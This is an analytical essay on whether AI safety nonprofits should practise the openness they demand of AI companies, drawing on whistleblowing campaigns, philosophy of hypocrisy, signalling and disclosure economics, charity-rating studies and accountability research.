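In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, began a campaign urging those companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 30 organisations and experts back the campaign, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. AIWI's *AI Companies* page sets two levels. At Level 1 a company publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects and how investigations work. At Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of whistleblowers have since left the company. Of the six companies on the page, only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2.

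OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over agreements that seemed to stop staff from going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own without a scandal prompting it, and that another company, which AIWI would not name, had sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. By 2026 OpenAI had revised its policy again after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026).

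AIWI's evidence is mostly about the value of internal reporting. It cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, in which firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and it isn't direct evidence about publishing the policy. The case for publication rests more on the arguments that outsiders need to read a policy to judge it, that critics can help improve a published policy, and that the documents contain no trade secrets.

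All of that is equally true of a nonprofit. Imagine a researcher at an evaluator who believes her director softened a report to keep an AI company's cooperation. She knows something outsiders don't, and she may lose her job for saying it. AIWI's ratings cover no nonprofits, but its supporters could publish their own policies with very little work. Level 2 makes less sense for them. In a team of eight, publishing a figure of one complaint would more or less identify the person who made it, and an anonymous channel would offer little anonymity unless complaints went to someone outside the organisation.

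### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

If one of those supporters has no whistleblowing policy of its own, its complaint about Meta is no less true, but the supporter may have lost what philosophers call standing to blame. *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame* describes this as the idea that one person may be unable to blame another legitimately even though the other deserves blame.

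G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, wrote one of the first discussions of the subject, *Casting the First Stone* (2006). It begins with a remark by Israel's ambassador to Britain that nothing could justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians. Without defending terrorism, Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn it, and considered two retorts that can silence a critic without showing that the critic is wrong: "you do it too" and "you helped to bring this about". *Terror and civil liberties* (Bertram, 2003) summarises the second as the claim that people who leave others with only immoral means disqualify themselves from complaining when those others use them. A safety group that asks AI companies for openness but hides its own conduct invites the first retort. A funder that had helped to start an AI company, and later complained about how dangerous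 the company was, would invite the second.

These retorts are easy to make, and Cohen faced one himself. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?* argues that he had no standing to voice his own condemnation of Israel because it was ungrounded and came from anger. A hearing on an AI bill could go the same way, with each side disputing the other's standing instead of discussing the bill.

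Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites should lose their standing to criticise others. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that blaming someone commits the critic to examining their own conduct. In his view, hypocrites skip this step and so treat other people as less than equals, subject to a kind of criticism from which they exempt themselves. Patrick Todd (2019) argues more simply that hypocrites lack standing because they are not really committed to the value they appeal to. He thinks this also accounts for Cohen's retort about involvement. Isserow and Klein hold that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority, and can do so in several ways.

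On Wallace's view, a group that has honestly examined why it keeps its donors private, and would accept the same reason from a company, has probably met the requirement for blaming others. But Todd's view implies that publishing good reasons is not enough if the group's conduct shows that it doesn't much care about openness. Macalaster Bell doubts that hypocrites lose the standing to blame at all, since their blame can still teach a wrongdoer something.

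Even if Bell is wrong, standing matters to less of a safety group's work than it may seem. It matters for blame, such as "Anthropic should be ashamed of this", but not for proposals, such as "this bill needs an audit clause", which can be good even when a hypocrite makes them. A senator would be making a mistake to vote down a sensible clause because its sponsor has a secretive donor.

### Companies build the dangerous systems

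The best answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that AI companies owe disclosure because they build hazardous things. Safety organisations do not build such things, so they can ask for disclosure without owing the same in return. Laws in California and New York support this. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its main duties fall on large companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and New York exempts universities doing academic research.

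This defeats the simple version of the consistency argument, which says that a group must do whatever it asks of others. It does not remove every duty, because safety groups don't base all their demands on hazard. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". AIWI heads one of its arguments "Trust is not enough". Both are saying that outsiders should not have to take an interested party's word. Safety groups are interested parties too, because they want to keep their donors and get bills passed. The sensible test is whether the reason a group gives for each demand also applies to the group.

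The whistleblowing policy passes that test, and so does the duty not to mislead people about risk. Lawmakers can make bad decisions about legislation when campaigners exaggerate a danger, as they can when companies play one down. A statute that punished campaigners for misleading statements about AI risk might well conflict with free speech, but campaigners could voluntarily adopt the companies' rule, including its exception for reasonable mistakes. A group that publishes a finding should also explain its method and, if it has left something out, say what kind of thing and why.

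The asker should also disclose its ties. Transformer's article quotes an employee of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and discloses in the next sentence that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. It ends with a note that the author's partner works at Google DeepMind. The article criticises Google, and Transformer's published standards bar reporters from covering companies that employ their spouses, so a strict reader might ask whether disclosure was enough.

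Most groups don't need frameworks for catastrophic risk or 72-hour deadlines, because they don't handle anything hazardous themselves. But an evaluator with access to an unreleased model, or a researcher who has worked out how to make a model help with a pathogen, needs a security plan for the same reason Anthropic does.

### How audiences treat hypocrites

A group can have the standing to criticise others and still be ignored. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) reports five studies, based on short stories, of how people react to critics who don't follow their own advice. In one, 619 people recruited online read about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs or a student cheating in an exam, and rated a character who had or had not condemned it. Condemnation made the character seem more trustworthy and less likely to do the same thing, as long as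 participants weren't told how the character behaved.

The other studies explain why exposure is so damaging. Participants found condemning a wrong a more convincing sign of good conduct than saying "I don't do that", and they judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had directly lied about their own behaviour. But when hypocrites admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned, participants no longer judged them harshly. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help. People seem to mind the false impression hypocrites give of their own conduct more than the inconsistency.

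If this is right, a safety group that demands openness implies, intentionally or not, that it is open itself, and the easiest remedy is to correct that impression. It could write: "We ask AI companies to name their owners. We do not name our own donors, because two of them work in the industry and fear for their jobs." Some readers would dislike the policy, but they could not say that the group had misled them. Admitting to something else, such as a late tax filing, would not correct the impression.

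Attari, Krantz and Weber studied a case nearer to public policy. In *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016), they reported two large online surveys about a fictional researcher who advises people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. They randomly varied what participants learned about the researcher's own carbon footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and weakened participants' stated intentions to save energy. The effects were large whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

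In 2019 the same three researchers found that a communicator's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies they recommended. The loss was much smaller if the communicator had since cut their emissions, so an organisation that starts publishing its donors late may still benefit from doing so.

The 2019 result is the closest match to AI, because safety groups mostly ask the public to support laws rather than to change their own habits. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, though. A researcher who flies everywhere is doing what he tells others not to do, while a nonprofit that keeps its donors private has not hidden the test results of a dangerous model. An audience would have to see hiding donors and hiding test results as the same fault, and opponents will certainly encourage them to. The surveys also measured what people said they would do after reading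 a few lines about a stranger, whereas a legislator's aide who has worked with Encode for months knows far more about it. The experiments make it likely that visible inconsistency reduces a safety group's credibility with the public, but they don't show by how much.

### The AI Alliance and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In December 2023 Meta, IBM and more than 50 other founding members announced the AI Alliance, which promised to advance "open, safe, responsible AI". In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, the scholar Wai Chee Dimock accused Meta and IBM of not keeping that promise. Much of her evidence concerns how the companies treat workers, which doesn't show whether they are open about their AI. She cites a lawsuit by Kenyan content moderators over pay and conditions at Meta, Meta's mass layoffs, and IBM's plan to let AI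 take over back-office jobs. Her most relevant example is an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos, which Meta announced within a day of the Alliance's launch, but her complaint there is about privacy more than secrecy. She also allows that Meta's openly released Llama models might turn out to be less unsafe than OpenAI's closed ones.

Evidence of hypocrisy has to show that the critic breaks the rule they want others to keep. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to showing this because it measures disclosure directly. Its team, mostly university researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, from training data to the effects of use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. IBM scored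 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Meta lost 29 points in a year and came last among the six companies that appear in every edition, having led that group in 2023. The team changed many of the indicators for 2025, so part of the general decline may come from a harder test, but that can't explain the gap between IBM and Meta, and Dimock's charge fits Meta much better.

The index is in much the same position as a safety group, since it asks companies for openness and publicly marks down those that fall short. It seems to have anticipated the objection that it should be open too. The first edition listed each author's ties to the companies being scored, and said it deliberately took a broad view of what might count as a conflict. Each company also received its scores before publication and could dispute them.

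A footnote on the first page of the 2025 edition discloses that Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the footnote, the team had already settled the scores, Klyman then left the project, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Bommasani is also a co-author, so the review was internal. A sceptic at Meta might have preferred an outside reviewer, but the footnote provides the names and dates needed to make that objection.

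## Can openness show that a group's motives are what it says?

Anyone who reads the footnote about Kevin Klyman's move to Google can check the transparency index for bias, but they can't see why he worked on it. Motives are harder to publish than job dates, because an AI safety group that only wanted influence would say the same thing as one that wanted influence to prevent a catastrophe.

### Ngo's three claims about power

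Richard Ngo raised this problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a post written while he worked at OpenAI. He first argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring job and grant applicants who already worry about AI risk, recruiting students, and withholding research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ngo did not call anyone selfish, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without seeking some power. But he thought safety groups did so more than most other advocates, because they focus on results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.

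Ngo's second claim was that the world defends itself against people who seem to be gaining power, whatever their reasons. He cited public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of decisions not to release models, conspiratorial journalism about the field, and the rise of a movement for faster AI development and open-source models. He thought it sensible to judge a policy by who would gain power from it, because people often invent arguments to justify what they already wanted. His third claim was that power-seeking strategies will have more extreme results over time. As more people realise that control over AI matters, those who are best at winning power struggles will join in.

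A group that sincerely believes a bill will save lives will raise money, court senators and hire people who agree with it, but so would a group that cared only about its own importance. Ngo wrote that an external observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when sincere and selfish plans lead to the same outcomes.

He suggested that safety groups work more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop anyone from concentrating power through AI. He also wanted them to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether those people are competent and sensible under stress. In a later edit he added that people should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, since anyone who does will be tempted to control everyone who might spoil the plan. These remedies mostly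 make a group's motives matter less by reducing how much power it accumulates, and none of them proves to a sceptic that those motives are good.

In a talk published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Ngo argued that rules against lying and fraud are a good guide for someone running a company or a charity. Politics has few such clear rules, he said, so acting with integrity there means doing the right things for the right reasons. If he is right, outsiders can't judge a group's political integrity just by checking whether it broke a rule, because they would also need to know its reasons, which they can't see.

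### What Ngo's critics said

Ngo's post about how hard it is to judge people's motives did not at first mention that he worked at OpenAI. After commenters objected, he added a disclaimer saying that he did and that OpenAI had not reviewed the post. One commenter argued that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group and would probably benefit if those groups had less. The commenter thought Ngo was sincere, but suspected that people who stay at a company tend to hold beliefs that suit it. Ngo replied in the post that everyone already knows companies seek power. He has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold. The disclaimer gave readers a fact they needed, but they still had to decide for themselves what it implied about his motives.

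Other critics doubted the comparison with other movements. One asked whether Ngo was sure that safety groups seek power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society did. Ngo said that of course he wasn't sure, and he had no measurements, so this part of his first claim is an informed impression.

Another reply was that environmental campaigners would have faced a backlash however modestly they behaved, because environmental laws make polluters pay for damage and nobody likes new costs. Much of the opposition to AI safety bills probably has the same cause. A company that would have to pay for audits has a reason to fight an audit bill even if it fully trusts the sponsors' motives, so openness won't win it over. This reply applies less to undecided legislators and voters, who have less at stake and more reason to care who is behind a bill.

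A later reviewer, commenting on the post, scored it zero for lasting value. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought that he and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation. The reviewer argued that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue turns partisan, and that only a change to the electoral system, such as proportional voting, would prevent this. Safety groups would therefore have to trade public attention against support from both parties. The reviewer gave no evidence specific to AI, but if the argument is right, openness won't much change how voters take sides. It could still help a senator's aide decide whether to trust a group's draft clause.

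### When disclosure separates the sincere from the insincere

Economists have a standard way of thinking about claims that anyone can make. Michael Spence developed it in 1973 for job applicants, who all say they are able. He argued that an act can show that someone has the quality they claim if it would be a greater burden for someone who lacked it. Such an act is called a costly signal.

Two groups might both say they want to reduce the danger from AI, when one is sincere and the other secretly works for a chip company that wants to slow down a rival. Each has to decide whether to publish a full list of its donors.

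1. Being believed is worth 5 to either group, in whatever units they care about. Being thought insincere is worth 0.
2. Publishing costs the sincere group 2, in staff time and a few awkward news stories.
3. Publishing costs the insincere group 8, because it would have to give up the chip company's money before it had a list fit to show anyone.
4. The sincere group gains 5 − 2 = 3 by publishing, so it publishes. The insincere group would end up with 5 − 8 = −3, so it stays silent.
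5. The public can now tell the groups apart, and it can do so without taking anybody's word about motives.

This works because the value of being believed, 5, lies between the two costs. If the sincere group's cost rose to 6, perhaps because opponents had started to harass the donors it names, it would get 5 − 6 = −1 from publishing, so it would stay silent too. Both groups would then behave the same way, and people who saw a silent group would learn nothing about it and keep whatever beliefs they already had.

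The signal also fails if the insincere group loses too little by disclosing. If the chip company can route its money through a 501(c)(4), whose donors stay private, the insincere group can publish a respectable-looking list and lose only, say, 4. It will then publish too, and sensible readers will stop treating a donor list as proof of sincerity.

| Case | Sincere group's cost | Insincere group's cost | Who publishes | What the public learns |
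|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 8 | Only the sincere group | Which group is which |
| Donors face harassment | 6 | 8 | Neither | Nothing |
| Money is easy to disguise | 2 | 4 | Both, until readers stop believing the lists | Nothing |

What people assume about silent groups matters as well as the costs. Suppose the costs are again 2 and 8, but hardly any safety group publishes its donors and people think 70 per cent of safety groups are sincere. They judge a silent group accordingly, so silence is worth 70 per cent of 5, or 3.5. A sincere group that published would end up with only 3, so it is better off keeping quiet. If nearly every sincere group published, people would assume a silent one was insincere, silence would be worth 0, and the same group would publish. A field can therefore stay secretive because no single group has a reason to publish, even when the cost of disclosure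 is low. Reputable groups that want openness to count as evidence of sincerity would do better to start publishing together.

Real disclosures vary a lot in how well they fit this model. Epoch AI's list of gifts is useful to readers, but it is probably a weak signal of good motives, because Epoch's largest donor is a well-known foundation and a group that only wanted influence could easily publish a similar list. METR's refusal of donations from staff at leading AI companies is a better signal, because it means giving up money and would hurt an evaluator that hoped to be funded by those companies. But it is evidence against only one motive, since a group backed by a rich foundation can easily turn down company money and still want power.

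Acts that give power away are the most convincing evidence against the motive that worried Ngo. An organisation might back a regulator that it has no hope of staffing with its friends, or pay for research by its critics. Following his advice about legitimacy also gives power away, because a group that helps the public form its own view will sometimes find that the public disagrees. Someone who wanted control would lose a lot by that. A determined cynic could still say that the group is giving up power now to gain more later, and nobody outside the group knows how much it is really giving up. The 2 and the 8 are invented numbers, and a real senator would have to guess at them.

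### Why silence should look like bad news, and often doesn't

Spence's argument is about acts, but a related one is about facts that a group can prove if it chooses, such as the result of an outside review. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why people who hold such facts might end up revealing nearly all of them.

Suppose five groups have each paid for an outside review of their work, and the reviewers give them five different scores, from 1 to 5. A group can keep its score private but can't fake it. If all five stayed silent, donors would assume that each had the average score, 3. The groups with 4 and 5 don't want to be taken for average, so they publish. The remaining three average 2, so the group with 3 publishes. The last two average 1.5, so the group with 2 publishes. Only the group with 1 is still silent, and everyone can work out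 its score. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, the public could assume that a group withholding its donor list or a review was hiding something bad.

According to Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, the result requires that the discloser and its audience interpret the information the same way, that the audience know the discloser has it, and that publishing it be free and credible. Safety groups often fail to meet the first condition. Someone who admires Coefficient Giving will take its grant as a sign of quality, while someone who thinks it is trying to run AI policy will take the same grant as a warning. The group then can't clearly rank its news from good to bad, so the process can't start.

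The economist Ronald Dye relaxed the condition that the audience knows who has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the part of his work that later economists took up, a manager may have no information and no way to prove that he has none.

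Adding five more groups to the example shows the effect. These groups never paid for a review, would have scored 3 on average, and can't prove that no review exists. Groups with scores of 3, 4 and 5 still publish. The silent groups are now the five without reviews and the two with scores of 1 and 2, and their average is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, about 2.6. A group that scored 1 or 2 therefore looks better if it says nothing, and the unravelling stops. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example about a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows that the goods are poor, the seller keeps quiet, and buyers may suppose that the test didn't work.

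A funder that commissions a review of its grants and gets disappointing results is in the same position as this seller, because it may be tempted to keep them quiet. It can remove that temptation by announcing the review before it starts and giving a date for the results. If it then published nothing, the public would not think it was silent because it had no review to publish.

Cost is the other common explanation for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines it with Dye's explanation by assuming that each company knows what disclosure would cost it but investors can only guess. A company with nothing to disclose is treated as one whose cost is infinite. In this model, when costs are low or a company's value is very uncertain, more uncertainty about the costs makes disclosure less likely. The model fits safety groups well, because when a small nonprofit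 won't name its donors, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding an embarrassing donor or protecting one who is nervous about being named.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common assumption. If disasters are common enough, investors will think so badly of a silent company that it is better off disclosing. When the researchers fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that many managers had volunteered bad news, which the older models with a single fixed cost rule out.

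All of these models assume that the audience reasons correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more if the guess was high. Players mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many of those guessing were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing, and the players who hid their numbers predicted these guesses accurately on average.

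The guessers made their mistake only when they lacked repeated feedback about what the other side had hidden. The public gets very little such feedback about nonprofits. A donor who gives to a secretive group will probably never learn what was missing from its website, so silence hurts the group less than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. Journalists can make the public somewhat more suspicious, but only of the organisations they look into.

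AI companies already take advantage of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies share more about what their models can do than about the risks, for which they earned only 32 per cent of the available points. Good test results help to sell a model, so companies have a reason to publish them. Safety groups rightly complain about this pattern, but a funder that publicises its best grants and never mentions its failures does much the same.

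### Whether donors notice

Nonprofits have tried for years to send credible signals, so it is possible to check whether anyone receives them. One method is a voluntary code of conduct. *Trust but Verify?* (Prakash and Gugerty, 2010) explains that nonprofits join such codes to set themselves apart and to show donors that they spend donations as promised. But the codes vary in quality, and some may have been designed to obscure information. Prakash and Gugerty call these "charity washes" and think a code's design helps to predict whether it will work.

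*Signaling Virtue* (Gugerty, 2009) suggests that a good design might include high standards, high fees and rigorous checks on compliance. The logic is the same as for the donor list, because a badly run charity would find the checks harder to pass than a well-run one would. But strict rules also place a greater burden on the good members. Tremblay-Boire, Prakash and Gugerty warn in *Regulation by Reputation* that an expensive code may not do much good if too few organisations join. A code for AI safety groups would soon face this problem, since there aren't many of them. If it required members to name every donor, it would exclude groups whose supporters work at AI companies and fear for their jobs, and the public would be wrong to think worse of those groups for staying out.

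It is less clear whether outsiders notice who has joined. For *The Regulation of International NGOS*, Crack (2017) interviewed 26 people at 11 leading international organisations about the INGO Accountability Charter, a global code for such groups. Her interviews help explain why organisations sign up, but people inside an organisation are poorly placed to report what the public thinks of its membership.

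Research on charity ratings gives more direct evidence about donors. Charity Navigator, the largest charity evaluator in the United States, gives charities up to four stars. *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) followed 90 nonprofits in the state of Washington from 2004 to 2007 and found that changes in their ratings tended not to affect donations. Prakash and Szper then interviewed ten charities, which believed that donors relied on familiarity, word of mouth and a charity's visibility in its community. The paper concludes that the type of information matters more than the amount. Donors wanted to know whether a charity was effective, but the ratings mostly measured how it divided its spending.

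A sample of ninety charities in one state could easily miss a modest effect. Yörük (2016), in *Charity Ratings*, used 5,400 charities and compared those whose underlying scores fell just below the threshold for an extra star with those just above it. Such charities are almost identical, so a difference in their donations is probably due to the star. Yörük found that the effect was generally minor and often statistically insignificant. In 2013, however, he had reported that small charities received roughly 28 per cent more in donations when they rose from two stars to three or from three to four. This would make sense if donors already have an opinion of well-known charities such as the Red Cross but need help judging ones they have never heard of.

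The largest of these studies did find a general effect. Jennifer Mayo analysed about 9,000 charities from 2002 to 2019 and reported that donations rose by about 6 per cent when Charity Navigator raised a charity's rating to three or four stars (*Charities can get a 6% donations boost when Charity Navigator gives them more stars*, The Conversation). The academic version, *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021), examines how charities respond as well as donors, since an incentive to improve can also be an incentive to manipulate the rating. Donors may not judge each charity separately. *Collective reputations*, a study of 3,120 charities, found that donations to a charity also rise and fall with its peers' ratings.

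The most relevant study, *Do Nonprofit Ratings Help Donors Make Better Decisions?* (Haque, 2026), examines the seals that GuideStar, a database of nonprofits, awards to organisations that upload information about themselves. The study used more than a million yearly records from 2014 to 2018. Organisations with any seal received about 7 per cent more in donations than those without one, and those with platinum, the highest level, received 34 per cent more than unrated ones. Some of this difference may have another cause, since a charity that works hard for a platinum seal may also work hard at fundraising.

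Donors did not penalise poorly performing organisations that held a seal, which should worry anyone who hopes to signal good motives. CharityWatch, a rival rating service with an interest in saying so, complains that such seals reward charities for uploading data that nobody independently analyses. If Haque is right, the seals persuade donors without helping them to separate good charities from bad ones. This is the case in the earlier example where the insincere group can easily publish its lists, except that here readers still believe them.

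These studies are mostly about ordinary charities and their donors. A foundation that gives an AI safety group $20 million can ask for whatever documents it wants, so it doesn't need a seal. The results are a better guide to how the public might react than to how large funders would, because most people who visit a safety group's website have as little time to study it as someone choosing a charity.

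### Openness and citizens' trust

Most people affected by AI policy are not donors, and the closest evidence on how they respond to openness comes from experiments on government. In 2013 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues published three experiments in the Netherlands and three matching ones in South Korea, testing whether transparency makes citizens trust government more. The effects were small and sometimes negative, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. People who learn how an institution works may find it messier than they had imagined.

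The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht found something similar in a 2011 experiment on setting priorities in health care, where showing people more about a decision could make it seem less legitimate. In a 2014 study using short fictional accounts of decisions in schools, she and three colleagues found that openness did make participants more willing to accept how a decision had been made. But decision-makers who met behind closed doors and carefully explained themselves afterwards usually did as well as those who let people watch. Open meetings did better only when the people in them behaved almost ideally, by listening and giving reasons.

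This is good news for an organisation such as Encode, which could hardly let the public watch its negotiations over SB 53 but could explain them afterwards. An explanation from a real lobby group would meet more suspicion, though, because schools have an accepted right to make their decisions and nobody elected Encode. People who read a short fictional story also have no political loyalties to its characters.

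The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that openness produces trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, she observed that public bodies were publishing more than ever, yet people did not seem to trust them more. She thought deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't. A patient, for example, trusts a doctor partly because the doctor keeps secrets. She also feared that people who know strangers will read their every word will write evasively, so a rule against secrecy produces more deception. And a mass of published material is little use to readers who can't check it or question the people who wrote it.

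O'Neill's observation about the trend is weak evidence, since many things affect trust and it might have fallen further without the publications. Her point about evasive writing is better, but it applies to some disclosures much more than others. Staff who must publish their internal emails will soon write them for the public, but they can't reword a donor's name or the size of a gift. Her argument therefore counts against publishing everything, but much less against publishing particular facts that outsiders can check.

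*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar view about AI companies, warning that "transparency in itself does not guarantee accountability or redress". To counter "transparency washing", or publishing material for show, it recommends making disclosures public, setting clear standards for them, and planning in advance how people will analyse them and act on the findings. A safety group could do something comparable by publishing its donors in the same format every year and naming someone to answer questions about them.

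O'Neill wanted people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, which is a better aim than raising trust in general. By this standard, a fall in trust can be a success. If a group reveals that a chip company pays for its work, readers ought to trust it less, but this would count as a failure in an experiment that measured only average trust. By the same standard, Haque's study is more worrying than the government experiments, because its donors gave more to organisations with seals whether or not the organisations performed well.

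Most people will never examine a safety group closely enough to make this distinction. Journalists, legislators' staff and rival researchers sometimes will, and they are more likely to know which questions a group has left unanswered. A group that wants to be believed about its motives should write its disclosures for these readers and include amounts, dates and the reasons for its decisions. It should also expect some of them to use the material against it.

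## Does publishing its reasoning make an organisation reason better?

When an AI safety group publishes a report, a rival researcher may find a mistake in it. The self-discipline argument for openness is that people who expect such scrutiny think more carefully, so the group's own staff may find the mistake first. If the argument is right, a group has a reason to publish its reasoning even when doing so wins it no trust.

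An analyst at a campaign group might draft a claim that a bill would prevent most serious AI accidents, and colleagues who all support the bill might not ask what "most" means. If she knows the group will publish her sources and calculations, she has a reason to check them before a stranger does. If she also has to record a forecast, such as how many incidents companies will report in the law's first year, she can't persuade herself afterwards that she expected whatever happened. Her director might also drop a plan to pay for letters from supposedly independent groups once he pictures himself explaining it in public.

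People can get some of this benefit without publishing anything. Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* quotes a rule that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses to make decisions. Christiano picks the action whose consequences he would like best if picking it caused everyone to know he is the kind of person who would. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he considers the harm of the other person having known all along that he would break it. Like Kant's publicity test, this rule needs only an imaginary audience, but the person imagining the audience decides what it notices, so it misses things that real readers notice.

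### Habryka on incentives and Elster on hypocrisy

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, once thought that power should go to people with a record of good general judgement. By the time he wrote *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019), he had come to believe that people form accurate opinions largely where their income and social standing depend on accuracy, so someone can be excellent on one subject and hopeless on another. Because powerful positions tend to come with bad incentives, he thought that competent people who hold them often have less accurate beliefs than competent people who don't. In a note on a later copy of the essay, he said it was mostly about keeping one's own thinking sane. A director whose donors give more after every frightening report should therefore worry about how those donations affect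 her own opinions.

Habryka called it a major mistake for an organisation to try to be accountable to some vague idea of "the public". In his account, someone misunderstands a statement, so the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until a PR department handles all communication and outsiders learn nothing true. He preferred to have a small group of trusted people examine the organisation very closely, ideally where a wider audience can observe. A group that is too small or thinks too much like the organisation will miss things. His evidence is his own experience working in several influential organisations, and he described the ideas as early-stage.

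The political theorist Jon Elster gave a less flattering account of how an audience improves people. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the convention that wrote the US constitution in secret in 1787 with the French assembly that debated in public from 1789 to 1791. Speakers who care only about themselves can't say so in public, because "this would be good for me" persuades nobody else. They have to appeal to the common good, a pressure Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". That appeal then limits what they can ask for. For example, an evaluator that wants a testing law because it hopes for contracts will have to praise independent testing in general, and will look foolish if it later opposes a clause that lets its competitors do the tests.

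But Elster found that publicity also did damage. The secret debates in Philadelphia were often of high quality, while the public ones in France were full of rhetoric and demagoguery. James Madison later explained that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to keep their positions for the sake of consistency. Secrecy also made it easier to strike hard bargains, including one between the slaveholding and the commercial states.

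Italy used both closed committees and a public assembly to write its constitution after the Second World War. In *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, signed a motion to keep political programmes out of the constitution and then partly accepted the communist leader's case for including them. Damele thinks Fanfani could hardly have shifted like this in front of the full assembly. A safety group could similarly argue in private and publish its reasons once it has decided.

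### When accountability improves judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. It concludes that accountability reliably encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under rather narrow conditions. A policy group that publishes a report will often fail to meet several of these conditions.

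| What helps | Does a policy group's published report provide it? |
|---|---|
| People know they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion | Only if the group decided at the start to publish |
| They don't know what the audience thinks | Rarely with donors and allies, more often with outside reviewers |
| The audience wants accuracy | Most researchers do, but opposing lobbyists may not |
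| The audience is reasonably well informed | A few readers are |
| The audience cares how they reached a conclusion more than which one they reached | Seldom during a fight over a bill |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Staff may accept this of a legislator and deny it of an AI company's lawyers |

A 1989 experiment helps explain why the conditions matter. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tested a prediction that people cope with accountability in one of three ways. People who know the audience's view, and have not yet committed themselves, save effort by moving towards that view. Those who don't know the audience's view try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. Those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said. The results broadly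 supported the prediction.

A campaign group that endorses a bill in March and publishes its reasoning in June is in the last of these positions. Its analyst can no longer change the endorsement, so she will probably look for reasons why it was right. In an edited interview with Julie Beck of The Atlantic, Tetlock said that this kind of accountability makes people "more extreme and more rigid", and that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice" (Beck 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). People may assert their views even more strongly if they think the audience has no right to question them. For example, OpenAI's subpoena to Encode's lawyer probably did not make anyone at Encode more open-minded about SB 53.

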